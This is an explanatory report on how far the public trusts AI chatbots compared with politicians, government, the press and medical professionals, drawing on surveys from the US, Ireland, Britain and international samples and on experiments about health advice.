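# Public trust in AI chatbots compared with human institutions, and whether it matches their reliability

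## What does it mean to trust a chatbot, and when is that trust well placed?

An AI chatbot is a conversational program that runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to write fluent answers to almost any question. Surveys of public trust in chatbots seem to contradict one another. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants in a 2025 international survey trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while only 28% trusted elected officials to do so. But in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a summer 2026 poll of American adults, only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, and 49% had little or no such confidence.

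The best-known chatbots are ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Grok. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots and 24% do so at least once a day. In August 2024, only 33% said they had ever used one. The older question also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and dropped it, so the change of wording probably did not produce the rise. ChatGPT is the most popular, used by 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Gemini. Younger adults are more likely to use chatbots, with 66% of those under 30 doing so, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Among all adults, 42% use chatbots to look up information, 20% to seek medical advice and 13% to get news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that the share of people worldwide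 who get news from a chatbot each week rose from 7% to 10% in the Reuters Institute's latest annual survey.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a source. The most influential definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a limerick hardly needs trust because they have nothing to lose, but somebody who asks whether two medicines are safe together may have a lot to lose. Trust also requires more than predictability. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news. Employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves.

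Their model concerns people in organisations and covers only parties who seem to act of their own volition, which may exclude chatbots. Lee and See extended the concept to machines such as autopilots in *Trust in automation* (2004), arguing that people respond to technology socially. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition is enough for reading surveys, because a respondent can hold a trusting attitude toward a chatbot whether or not the chatbot has intentions.

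Reliance is whether a person accepts, checks or rejects an answer. Lee and See describe a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, in which trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Many things can come between the two, including workload, shortage of time and confidence in one's own judgment. For example, a clerk with a deadline may accept an answer she half doubts, and a pharmacist may check an answer she fully believes, because her profession requires it.

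Figures about use are poor evidence of trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Some of them surely trusted it, but others may only have been busy. Low use doesn't show distrust either. When Gallup asked Americans in May 2026 about their regular news sources, chatbots were the source they were least likely to name, according to Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). But people can have other reasons for not using chatbots. Of the American adults who never use one, 60% told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and 29% said the same of not knowing how.

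Reliability is how often a source is right on a given kind of question, regardless of what anyone thinks of the source. A chatbot may do very well on school chemistry and badly on the opening hours of a village library. Reliability can also change over time. The provider, meaning the company or state body that trains a model and sets its instructions, can replace the model from one day to the next, and users may then trust the new version because of their experience with the old one.

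One of the 192 participants in the study by Ryser and colleagues, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, shows how easily these ideas are confused. This person reported trusting ChatGPT's information completely where a mistake would do no harm, but only 70% to 80% where the answer had to be correct. The chatbot may be equally reliable in both situations, but it is reasonable to check its answers more when a mistake would do more harm, even with the same opinion of the source.

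### Ability and goodwill

Mayer and colleagues trace trust to judgments about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill within a particular field. Benevolence is how much the other party wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so a firm that openly and consistently put profit first would lack integrity to anyone who rejects that principle.

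These judgments can vary independently. A mentor may be brilliant and honest but feel no attachment to a junior colleague, who will then hesitate to confess a mistake. A kind mentor who does not understand the company can damage that colleague's career. In Pew's figures on chatbots, 45% of non-users gave distrust of the chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them, while 54% gave concern about how their personal information would be used, which better accuracy would not address.

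Accuracy tests can only partly settle whether a chatbot deserves trust. Researchers ask the chatbot questions with known answers and count how many it gets right, which measures its ability. Suppose a chatbot recommends a hotel and every fact it gives is true. It may still have passed over a better and cheaper one because its provider has a commercial arrangement with the first hotel, and a count of factual errors would not reveal this. If most of a chatbot's mistakes favoured its provider, an examiner would have grounds for suspicion. But a clean record is weak evidence of goodwill, since even a provider with other aims has every reason to be accurate where users can check.

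For machines, Lee and See translate ability into performance (what the system does), integrity into process (how it works) and benevolence into purpose (why its designers made it). On this account, a chatbot's goodwill is largely that of the people behind it, but the public does not seem to see it that way. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that participants in the 2025 international survey trusted chatbots but not the companies that make them.

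The distinction also weakens the opening contradiction. The international survey asked about acting in a person's best interests, which concerns goodwill, while the American poll asked whether information is reliable and factual, which concerns ability. Someone could consistently say yes to one and no to the other.

### Calibration

Where ability is concerned, one can compare trust with a record of right and wrong answers. Lee and See use the term calibration for the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. The simplest way to put a number on it is to ask people what share of a chatbot's answers they expect to be right, and then subtract the share that are right:

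calibration gap = average trust − average accuracy

A gap of zero means trust is calibrated on average. A positive gap is overtrust and a negative gap is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. If a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly, a user who expects 95% overtrusts it by 15 points, and a user who expects 60% undertrusts it by 20.

Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little both cause problems. In one of Lee and See's examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of their benefit.

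An average can hide errors that cancel out, however. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time on common topics and 50% of the time on obscure ones, and a user asks equally often about both. She expects it to be right 75% of the time on common topics and 70% of the time on obscure ones. Her average trust and the chatbot's average accuracy are both 72.5%, so her calibration gap is zero. Yet she undertrusts it by 20 points on common topics and overtrusts it by 20 points on obscure ones. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

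A more practical difficulty is that surveys seldom ask for a percentage, and there is no agreed rule for converting "a fair amount of trust" into an expected share of right answers. A survey can show that trust is high or low, or that it has risen. Showing that it is too high also requires a measure of reliability on the same kind of question and a way to put both on one scale.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

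Even users whose trust is perfectly calibrated also need discrimination, the ability to accept a source's right answers and reject its wrong ones, because they have to deal with answers one at a time. Discrimination is good when a user accepts a large share of the source's correct answers and a small share of its incorrect ones. The difference between the two shares gives a simple score.

Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and two users, Ada and Ben, go through all 100.

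| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Acceptance rate for right answers | 80% | 97.5% |
| Acceptance rate for wrong answers | 80% | 10% |
| Difference between the rates | 0 points | 87.5 points |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 68 | 96 |

Ada and Ben both accept 80 answers, so on average their trust matches the chatbot's accuracy. But Ben can tell right answers from wrong ones, while Ada accepts both equally readily. She would do about as well by accepting each answer at random with an 80% chance.

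Ada would make more correct decisions by accepting every answer without reading it. If a correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, she makes 68, and accepting everything would give her 80. Her caution would not help even if wrong answers did more harm than right answers do good. As long as a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good, she would gain more by accepting everything. Beyond that point, she would do better to ignore the chatbot. Being equally sceptical of right and wrong answers therefore has no value, even when the overall level of scepticism matches the chatbot's record.

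Researchers have not always measured reliance in a way that would distinguish Ada from Ben. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Eight of them reported how often people agreed with the AI, a measure on which Ada and Ben are identical. Over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) are more informative measures.

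Ben may also have known the answers already, in which case he judged the chatbot well but learned nothing from it. To account for this, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, then let them revise it. Researchers can then look only at the cases where the person and the AI disagreed. They count how often people switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Surveys of trust can't show whether ordinary users are good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, so answering that question takes experiments like these.

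### Comparing two sources

Many surveys ask about several sources, and the headline finding is usually that people trust one more than another. This is comparative trust, and a person can rank two sources correctly while trusting both too much or too little. In an invented example, a chatbot is right 80% of the time on questions about public policy and a campaign leaflet is right 60% of the time. A reader who expects 95% from the chatbot and 75% from the leaflet ranks them correctly but overtrusts each by 15 percentage points. Another reader, who expects 50% and 30%, also ranks them correctly but undertrusts each by 30 points.

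When two sources are almost equally reliable, someone can estimate the accuracy of each quite well and still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a newspaper 76%. Someone who expects 77% from the chatbot and 79% from the newspaper is only three points off on each, but wrongly ranks the newspaper higher. That mistake does little harm. Overtrusting both sources by 15 points could do a great deal of harm, but the ranking would be correct, so a survey that recorded only the ranking would not detect the error.

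## Do people trust chatbots more than politicians, governments and the press?

The claim that people trust chatbots more than their leaders comes mostly from Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys by a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project. According to the project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, seven rounds drew more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, with roughly 1,000 in a typical round. According to its *Global Dialogues*, the organisers collect demographic data through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research studies. Participants then spend 15 to 60 minutes answering questions and deliberating on Remesh, a platform for large online discussions.

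In the fourth round, held in May 2025 with just over 1,000 participants in 68 countries, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Chatbots also ranked above civil servants, corporations and faith leaders. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher.

In the index, the Collective Intelligence Project makes a stronger claim, that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. The percentages don't establish this, because someone who trusts both is counted in the 58% who trust a chatbot and the 28% who trust officials, and may trust the official more. At least 30% of participants trusted a chatbot without trusting officials, because even if everyone who trusted officials also trusted a chatbot, they would account for only 28 of the 58 points. The share who trust a chatbot more could be a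 good deal higher, since people can also trust both to different degrees, but these percentages can't show whether it is.

The 58% is also the highest of several estimates. The index gives 55%, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50%, pooled across rounds from March, May and August 2025. All three estimates are far above the 28% for elected officials.

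Participants were less keen on letting AI make decisions for them. About 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, a share that rose slightly from round to round. Most participants did not agree, but the Collective Intelligence Project cites this result as evidence that people trust chatbots more than their representatives.

People can reasonably trust a chatbot to act in their best interests without wanting it to govern. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that most participants did not believe AI genuinely cares about them. Many of them presumably trust it in a more modest sense, perhaps to help with whatever they ask. An elected official has a harder job because she has to weigh the interests of thousands of people who want different things, whereas a chatbot helping a tenant write to his landlord doesn't have to consider the landlord.

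The Collective Intelligence Project's sample was 1,000 people in 68 countries, an average of about 15 per country, all of whom take part in online studies. The project calls this sample representative of the globe, but the results give some information about internet users across many countries and very little about the population of any one country.

### One American survey, two opposite headlines

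The AP-NORC poll is stronger on this point, though it covers only the United States. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, ran it with funding from USAFacts, a non-profit that publishes government data. They interviewed 1,036 adults between July 29 and August 10, 2026, almost all of them online. The respondents came from a panel that NORC recruits at random from American households, so this is a probability sample, with a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. But the response rate was only 10.3%, so people willing to answer surveys may still differ from those who are not.

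AP-NORC asked how much people trust information "about the government" from 15 sources, regardless of how often they use them. 7% trusted chatbots a great deal or quite a bit, the lowest share for any source. Federal agencies got 11%, the president 15%, national newspapers 20%, and public television and radio 27%, the highest share.

Chatbots came last, but a poll of this size cannot reliably detect the two-point gap between them and businesses, which got 9%. The four-point gap between chatbots and federal agencies is close to the limit of what it can detect. The difference is clearer after also counting people who trust a source a moderate amount, which gives 29% for chatbots and 44% for federal agencies. But about as many people did not trust the president at all (42%) as did not trust chatbots at all (41%).

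About half of respondents (51%) never get information about the government from a chatbot, and 11% do so daily. A low rating from someone who has never used a chatbot for this purpose may reflect a general suspicion of AI more than a judgment of its answers about government.

The same respondents also judged how often various things are "based on factual information", and chatbots did better than politicians. For chatbot results, 16% answered always or often, compared with 10% for policymakers' decisions, 10% for candidate debates, and 12% for either party's campaign messages. Media reporting got 18%, about level with chatbots.

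A journalist could therefore accurately headline this survey either "AI is the least trusted source on government" or "Americans think chatbots are more factual than policymakers".

These headlines don't contradict each other, because they compare different things. The question about trust covers only information about the government, where federal agencies ought to have an advantage, since tax officials presumably know the tax rules. The question about facts covers everything a chatbot produces, including recipes and help with algebra. It also compares a chatbot's results with policymakers' *decisions*, which can depend on values as well as facts. Two legislators may agree on how many people a tax would affect and still vote differently. Someone who thinks politicians mostly follow their values, or their donors, could give them a low score without thinking they lie.

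Chatbots also lead policymakers only in the share of favourable answers. The unfavourable shares were almost equal, with 41% saying that chatbots' results are rarely or never factual and 40% saying so of policymakers' decisions. More people chose "sometimes" for policymakers, so opinion about chatbots is more divided but not clearly better.

Other answers in the poll show that trust depends heavily on the task. When AP-NORC asked whom people trusted to give accurate information about the outcome of the November 2026 midterm elections, 15% trusted AI-powered search results, about the same as President Trump (17%) and Democratic candidates and their campaigns (19%). Government certifications of the results got the highest share, 34%. So Americans who have little trust in federal agencies for information can still trust officials to count votes. In another question, 9% were very or extremely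 likely to consider a piece of information factual if an AI bot or agent had verified it, compared with 19% if federal agencies had and 49% if scientists had.

### Ireland, online news and AI searches

Polling firms have asked for decades whether people trust various professions to tell the truth, and in Ireland the survey now includes AI. Adworld's *Influencers, Politicians and AI Rank Lowest in Ipsos B&A Trust Index* (2025) reports that 29% of Irish people trusted AI to tell the truth in 2025, compared with 23% for politicians, 32% for government ministers, 51% for journalists and 85% for scientists.

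A year earlier, AI ranked below both politicians and ministers, at 24% compared with 27% and 35% (Ipsos B&A, 2024). In that survey, interviewers telephoned 710 people in June 2024, read out a list of "different types of people" and asked whether they generally trusted each to tell the truth (Ipsos B&A, *Veracity Index 2024*, 2024). With a sample of that size, a three-point gap in either direction could easily be chance, so AI and ministers were roughly level in 2025. AI's six-point lead over politicians that year is harder to put down to chance.

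AI is an odd entry in a list of types of people, because a false statement from a chatbot may simply be an error, while one from a politician is a lie or at least careless. Respondents could also have taken "artificial intelligence" to mean ChatGPT or the fake videos that people see on social media. Someone who trusts a chatbot's answers but worries about fakes might reasonably answer no.

The Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report* is a much broader survey about news, covering 48 countries and territories in 2026. *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), gives its main findings. Some 37% of respondents trusted the news overall, and 20% trusted the news they find in AI answers. For comparison, 32% trusted news in search engines and 22% trusted news on social media.

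Comparing trust in chatbots with trust in the press partly means comparing the press with itself, because chatbots often draw on journalists' articles to answer questions about current events. Of those who use chatbots for news, 42% told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the original. People may be doubting whether the chatbot has relayed the story correctly. They have similar doubts about other intermediaries, and the two-point gap in trust between AI answers and social media suggests that much of the distrust is not specific to AI.

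AI did better in an American poll. Proof Strategies, a communications firm, surveyed 1,501 adults from November 10 to 14, 2025, and asked whether they trust various sources to provide reliable information. GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports that 37% trusted AI searches and 31% trusted the US government, and concludes that the answer is yes. But more people trusted local television (51%), local newspapers (47%), YouTube (41%), and national newspapers and cable news (39%) than AI searches.

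The 37% in the Proof Strategies poll is about five times the 7% who put much trust in chatbots in the AP-NORC poll nine months later. Part of the difference depends on which answers count as trust. If AP-NORC's respondents who trust chatbots a moderate amount are included, the share rises to 29%. The two polls still rank chatbots and government differently. Counted the same way, federal agencies get 44% in the AP-NORC poll and remain well ahead of chatbots, whereas the government is behind chatbots in the Proof Strategies poll. This may be because AP-NORC asked only about information on the government, while Proof Strategies asked about reliable information in general.

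### How low the human baseline is

Outranking a politician does not take much trust. For its *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), Ipsos interviewed 1,022 people aged 16 and over in Britain by telephone in November 2025. Nurses ranked first, with 92% trusting them to tell the truth, and doctors scored 85%. Government ministers scored 14% and politicians in general 9%, with only social media influencers lower, at 6%. The British list did not include AI, but if the British trusted it as much as the Irish do, it would have three times the politicians' score and most people would still not trust it.

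American figures for the government are similar. AP-NORC asked people how much they trust information from the federal government on 12 topics. The share who trusted it a great deal or quite a bit ranged from 11% for abortion to 19% for crime, with 16% for health care and 13% for elections and politics.

Trust in institutions is higher in some countries. Edelman, another communications firm, surveys trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations each year and averages the results into an index. Adworld's *Trust in Irish Institutions Continues to Erode According Edelman Trust Barometer* (2026) puts the 2026 index at 57 worldwide and at 47 in Ireland, a score Edelman classes as distrust. Other developed countries score close to Ireland, and gains in China, the United Arab Emirates and India did much to raise the global figure. A chatbot trusted equally in every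 country could therefore be trusted more than institutions in Ireland but less than institutions in India.

Within a country, trust in government varies with whether people feel they have a say in what it does. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a 2024 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which 69% of people who felt they had a say had high or moderately high trust, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. Tech and Social Cohesion connects this with the appeal of chatbots, which respond to anyone who writes to them. The connection is plausible, but the OECD's figures cover only governments and cannot confirm it.

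Trust in government also depends on who is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of people with at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats and rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans. A Democrat who now trusts a chatbot more than the government may therefore trust chatbots no more than before.

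The press has lost trust too, though it started from a higher level. The worldwide share of people who trust the news fell by three points in a year, and GIJN reports that it fell in 38 of 48 markets. Ireland's nine-point fall was one of the largest. Yet the Irish survey on truthfulness found a slight improvement for journalists in 2025, so the result seems to depend on when the survey was done, or on whether people think of reporters or of the news as a whole. In 26 countries, 70% of respondents thought that media owners have undue influence on the news, and the same share thought so of governments and politicians. People who think this doubt the goodwill of the press as well as its accuracy.

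Chatbots can gain on human sources because trust in chatbots rises, because trust in the human sources falls, or both. In the United States, AP-NORC found that 3% put much trust in chatbots for information about the government in 2024, and 18% in federal agencies. By 2026 the gap had shrunk from 15 points to 4, mostly because trust in the agencies fell. Chatbots gained four points, while federal agencies lost seven, the largest fall among the 15 sources according to USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem* (2026). The changes were more even in Ireland, where AI gained five points and politicians lost four, taking AI from three points behind politicians to six points ahead.

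Even so, Americans have become more favourable to chatbots. The share who consider chatbots' results always or often factual doubled from 8% to 16% in two years, overtaking the share who say the same of policymakers' decisions, which stayed at 10%.

### The pattern across the surveys

The table shows the share of people who expressed trust, with one row for each question.

| Survey | Date and sample | Question | AI | Politicians and government | Press |
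|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Social Cohesion, on Global Dialogues | May 2025; about 1,050 people, 68 countries | Trust to act in one's best interests | Chatbots 58% | Elected officials 28% | – |
| Adworld, on Ipsos B&A | 2025; Ireland | Trust to tell the truth | AI 29% | Politicians 23%, ministers 32% | Journalists 51% |
| GovTech, on Proof Strategies | November 2025; 1,501 US adults | Trust to provide reliable information | AI searches 37% | US government 31% | Local TV 51%, national newspapers 39% |
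| GIJN, on the *Digital News Report* | 2026; 48 markets | Trust in news | AI answers 20% | – | News overall 37% |
| AP-NORC | July–August 2026; 1,036 US adults | Much trust in information about the government | Chatbots 7% | Federal agencies 11%, president 15% | National newspapers 20%, public TV and radio 27% |
| AP-NORC | Same | Always or often factual | Chatbots 16% | Policymakers' decisions 10% | Media reporting 18% |

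The percentages in different rows are not comparable, because the questions and the answer scales differ, but the order within each row is informative.

People usually trust AI more than politicians as a class, as in Global Dialogues, in Ireland in 2025 and in the American question about facts. AI's lead is large only in Global Dialogues, and it tends to disappear when people rate particular office-holders. Irish people trusted ministers as much as AI or slightly more, and Americans trusted the president more than chatbots for information about the government.

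Results for governments as institutions are mixed. People trusted AI searches more than the US government in the Proof Strategies poll, and chatbots more than civil servants in Global Dialogues. But federal agencies were trusted more than chatbots for information about the government, and official certifications of election results were ahead of AI-powered search by 19 points. The government seems to do best on questions about jobs that only it can do.

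The press scores higher than AI on trust in every survey here that includes both. The lead is 22 points in Ireland and 17 in the *Digital News Report*. It is only two points for national newspapers in the Proof Strategies poll and for media reporting in AP-NORC's question about facts, which is too small to count as a real difference.

Global Dialogues was the only survey to find that most people trust AI, and the only one that asked about people's best interests. In the other surveys, 7% to 37% of people trust AI, so even where chatbots outrank politicians, only a minority trust them.

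## Do people trust chatbots more than doctors and other experts?

In surveys of trust, chatbots do much worse against doctors and scientists than against politicians. Even in Global Dialogues, the survey most favourable to chatbots, respondents trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots.

For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 how much they trusted the accuracy of information from AI chatbots, an expert in the subject, friends and family, online search, newspapers and television, and social media. Each participant rated all six sources on two topics chosen at random from a list of six, so about 640 people answered on each topic.

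| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust chatbots very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 24% |
| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
| Health issues | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

Experts and online search ranked above chatbots on every topic, and friends and family did on every topic except climate change. Newspapers and television ranked below chatbots on every topic, and social media ranked far below them. The surveys in the previous section found the reverse for the press. The sample may partly explain the difference, since participants came from Prolific, the website Global Dialogues also uses, and 93% of them had used a chatbot. A BBC and Ipsos study put that share at 58% in the UK in 2026.

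The results for law are very similar to those for health. About two-thirds of participants trusted chatbots at least somewhat on legal matters and fewer than a fifth trusted them very much, but participants trusted legal experts more. The question was about information, so the results don't show whether people would let a chatbot draft a will or prepare a defence.

The same tenant may also trust the solicitor more but ask the chatbot first, because the solicitor charges for her time and is not available at midnight. Enock and Margetts point out that people may choose a source they trust enough over one they trust more but find harder to reach.

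Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. People who used a chatbot at least once a week had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting chatbots, depending on the topic, after the researchers accounted for age, gender, education and politics. The largest ratio was for legal matters. If 45% of other people trusted chatbots, four times the odds would mean that 77% of regular users did, which is less than twice the share. The survey can't show whether use leads to trust or trust leads to use. At the same level of use, older people were slightly more trusting on health, law and elections, with 12% to 14% higher odds for each decade of age.

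### Who asks chatbots about health

There is much more evidence on health. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed a probability sample of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 32% had turned to AI for advice about their physical or mental health, while 80% had turned to a health professional and 68% to a search engine. In a May poll, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases among people aged 45 and over and people using AI for the first time.

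Most of these people ask about physical health. In the March poll, 27% of all adults had used AI to look up symptoms or conditions, 19% to explain a test result or diagnosis, 19% to compare treatments, and 16% to help decide whether to see a doctor. 28% of adults under 30 had asked about mental health, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over. So had 30% of people without health insurance, compared with 14% of people with it.

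When KFF asked users for their major reasons, 65% said they wanted a quick answer, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional, 36% felt more comfortable asking in private, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. Cost was a major reason for 19%, and 18% cited having no regular doctor or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave that last reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

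People in this last group may not have a doctor, so they aren't necessarily choosing a chatbot over one. NORC found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care, but these people may also differ from others in age and income.

One of KFF's questions does compare the two sources. In it, 18% of users said a major reason they used AI was that its information was as reliable as what a health professional would tell them. Another 47% called this a minor reason, so about two-thirds of users, or a fifth of all adults, gave it at least some weight. People can easily agree with a reason that a pollster reads from a list, so the true share who consider chatbots as reliable as doctors is probably lower, though unlikely to be negligible.

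### How far users trust the answers

Of those who had used AI for physical health, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of everyone else. Weighting the two groups by size gives roughly a third of all adults. For mental health, the figures were 62% and 16%. The 67% in the UK survey is close to the figure for American users, which makes sense because nearly everyone in the UK sample had tried a chatbot.

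Much of this approval is lukewarm. 92% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers about their physical health, but only 19% were very satisfied. Pew found a similar pattern in its October 2025 survey of 5,111 American adults. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports that 85% got health information from professionals at least sometimes and 22% from chatbots, and that professionals had the best ratings for quality. Only 18% rated the chatbots' information as extremely or very accurate, although nearly half found chatbots very convenient, according to Healthcare Dive.

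People can find an answer helpful without being sure that it is right. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments why Americans use AI chatbots for health* (2026), 46% of those who used chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% found it somewhat helpful. A chatbot can help a patient learn what "benign" means or which questions to ask about a scan, even if she would not rely on it for a diagnosis.

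Trust in a chatbot's accuracy also differs from trust in whoever holds the data. Only 29% of these users told Pew Research Center (2026) they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot. Yet in KFF's March poll, 41% of people who had used AI for health had uploaded test results, doctors' notes or similar records. Of those who had, 65% were concerned about the privacy of that information, though only a quarter were very concerned.

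In KFF's May poll, 80% of people were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a doctor or other professional, compared with 77% for family and friends, 61% for social media and 56% for AI chatbots. This confidence is different from trust in the source. Someone may feel confident about social media because she assumes most of what she sees there is false, and confident about her doctor because she assumes the doctor is right. A later section covers whether people can actually spot a chatbot's bad medical answers.

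KFF found that 58% of those who had asked AI about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had asked about mental health saw a mental health professional. Among all adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about physical health and had not followed up, about twice the share among older adults. Not following up may be harmless for a mild cold but dangerous for something worse. The figures do not show how the chatbot affected these decisions, since some who saw a doctor would have gone anyway and some who did not had never planned to.

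In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. These patients, who have more direct experience of care, generally supported using AI in health care, but they too preferred that doctors lead the decisions. The survey covered medical AI in general, including systems that read scans, and did not use a random sample.

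### The same advice from a nurse and from ChatGPT

Survey respondents have to imagine the advice they are judging, so someone who says he trusts doctors more may be picturing a careful doctor and a careless chatbot. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, avoided this problem by showing people the same advice attributed to different sources. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. In July 2025 they recruited 1,502 American adults from an opt-in panel and told each one, at random, that the advice came from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

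Every participant read three conversations. In one, a patient trying to lower cholesterol asked whether to eat eggs. In another, a patient with chest discomfort asked whether to go to the emergency room. The third was about freezing one's eggs to preserve fertility. In the first two, some participants read advice that fits common expectations, such as seeking emergency care for chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely.

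The human nurse scored highest in the cholesterol and chest pain cases. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of her advice at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. The difference between the two AI sources was small enough to be chance, so describing the AI as a medical specialist had no clear effect. The human nurse's lead was smaller when participants rated whether the patient should take the advice. On a scale from 1 to 4, she averaged 3.36, compared with 3.22 for ChatGPT and 3.20 for the AI nurse. After setting aside the other factors in the experiment, the source of the advice accounted for about 3% of the variation in credibility ratings and 1% of the variation in ratings of whether the patient should take it.

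Whether the advice sounded right mattered at least as much as who gave it. Expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility and surprising advice 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the nurse and the AI sources. For following the advice, the gap was 0.28 points, nearly twice the nurse's lead. The credibility gap was wider where more was at stake, at 0.48 points for chest pain and 0.20 for cholesterol. The surprising advice was also accurate, so participants rated good advice lower because it didn't match what they already believed, and they did so about equally for the nurse and for AI.

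The human nurse had a clearer advantage when participants judged the source itself. On seven-point scales, they rated her competence at 5.6 and the AI nurse's at 4.82, a difference of 0.58 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, her average rating was higher than about 72% of the AI nurse's ratings. For benevolence, the scores were 5.39 and 4.76, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations. ChatGPT scored about the same as the AI nurse on both measures, and all three sources scored above the middle of the scale. Participants saw no difference in political bias between AI and a human, although the researchers had expected them to consider AI less biased.

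Two features of the experiment affect how well its results apply to everyday life. The researchers excluded anyone who could not correctly name the source of the advice, and people who skim a message without looking at who sent it would presumably care less about the source. The human adviser was a nurse answering through an online portal. A doctor who knew the patient and had examined her might have had a larger lead.

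Landrum and colleagues attach most importance to their finding that the more sceptical participants were of medicine, the more competent they considered the AI nurse. Sceptics agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". The researchers suggest that AI may redistribute trust in health advice by attracting people who reject medical authority. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation was only 0.18, the analysis was exploratory, and there was no such relationship for ChatGPT, the only one of the two AI systems that people use. Sceptics considered the human nurse slightly less benevolent, but the link between scepticism and how competent they considered her was too weak to distinguish from chance.

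### When readers don't know who wrote the answer

People say they prefer human professionals, yet they can rate answers written by AI more highly when they don't know where the answers came from. An experiment by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) shows how both can be true. The researchers gave 142 people health answers written by either human professionals or a language model, and labelled each answer as coming from a professional or from AI. Participants did not know that some of the labels were false. They rated their trust in each answer on 13 items, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 5.

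| | Label: human professional | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by human professionals | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| Written by a language model | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Answers scored higher when they were labeled as human, whether a person or the AI had written them. The AI's answers also scored slightly higher than the human-written ones under either label. The label made an average difference of 0.22 points, nearly three times the 0.08-point difference made by the true author.

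When the labels are correct, professionals score higher than AI, 4.01 to 3.87. AI scores slightly higher if the labels are hidden or identical. A person could therefore prefer the AI's text in a blind test and tell a pollster that she trusts doctors more without contradicting herself, because the pollster's question is mostly about the label.

The AI's lead was small, and so was the sample, with 91% of participants under 35. Older patients might respond differently to the text or the label. The label's effect is the more reliable finding, and it is consistent with the nurse's lead in the larger American experiment.

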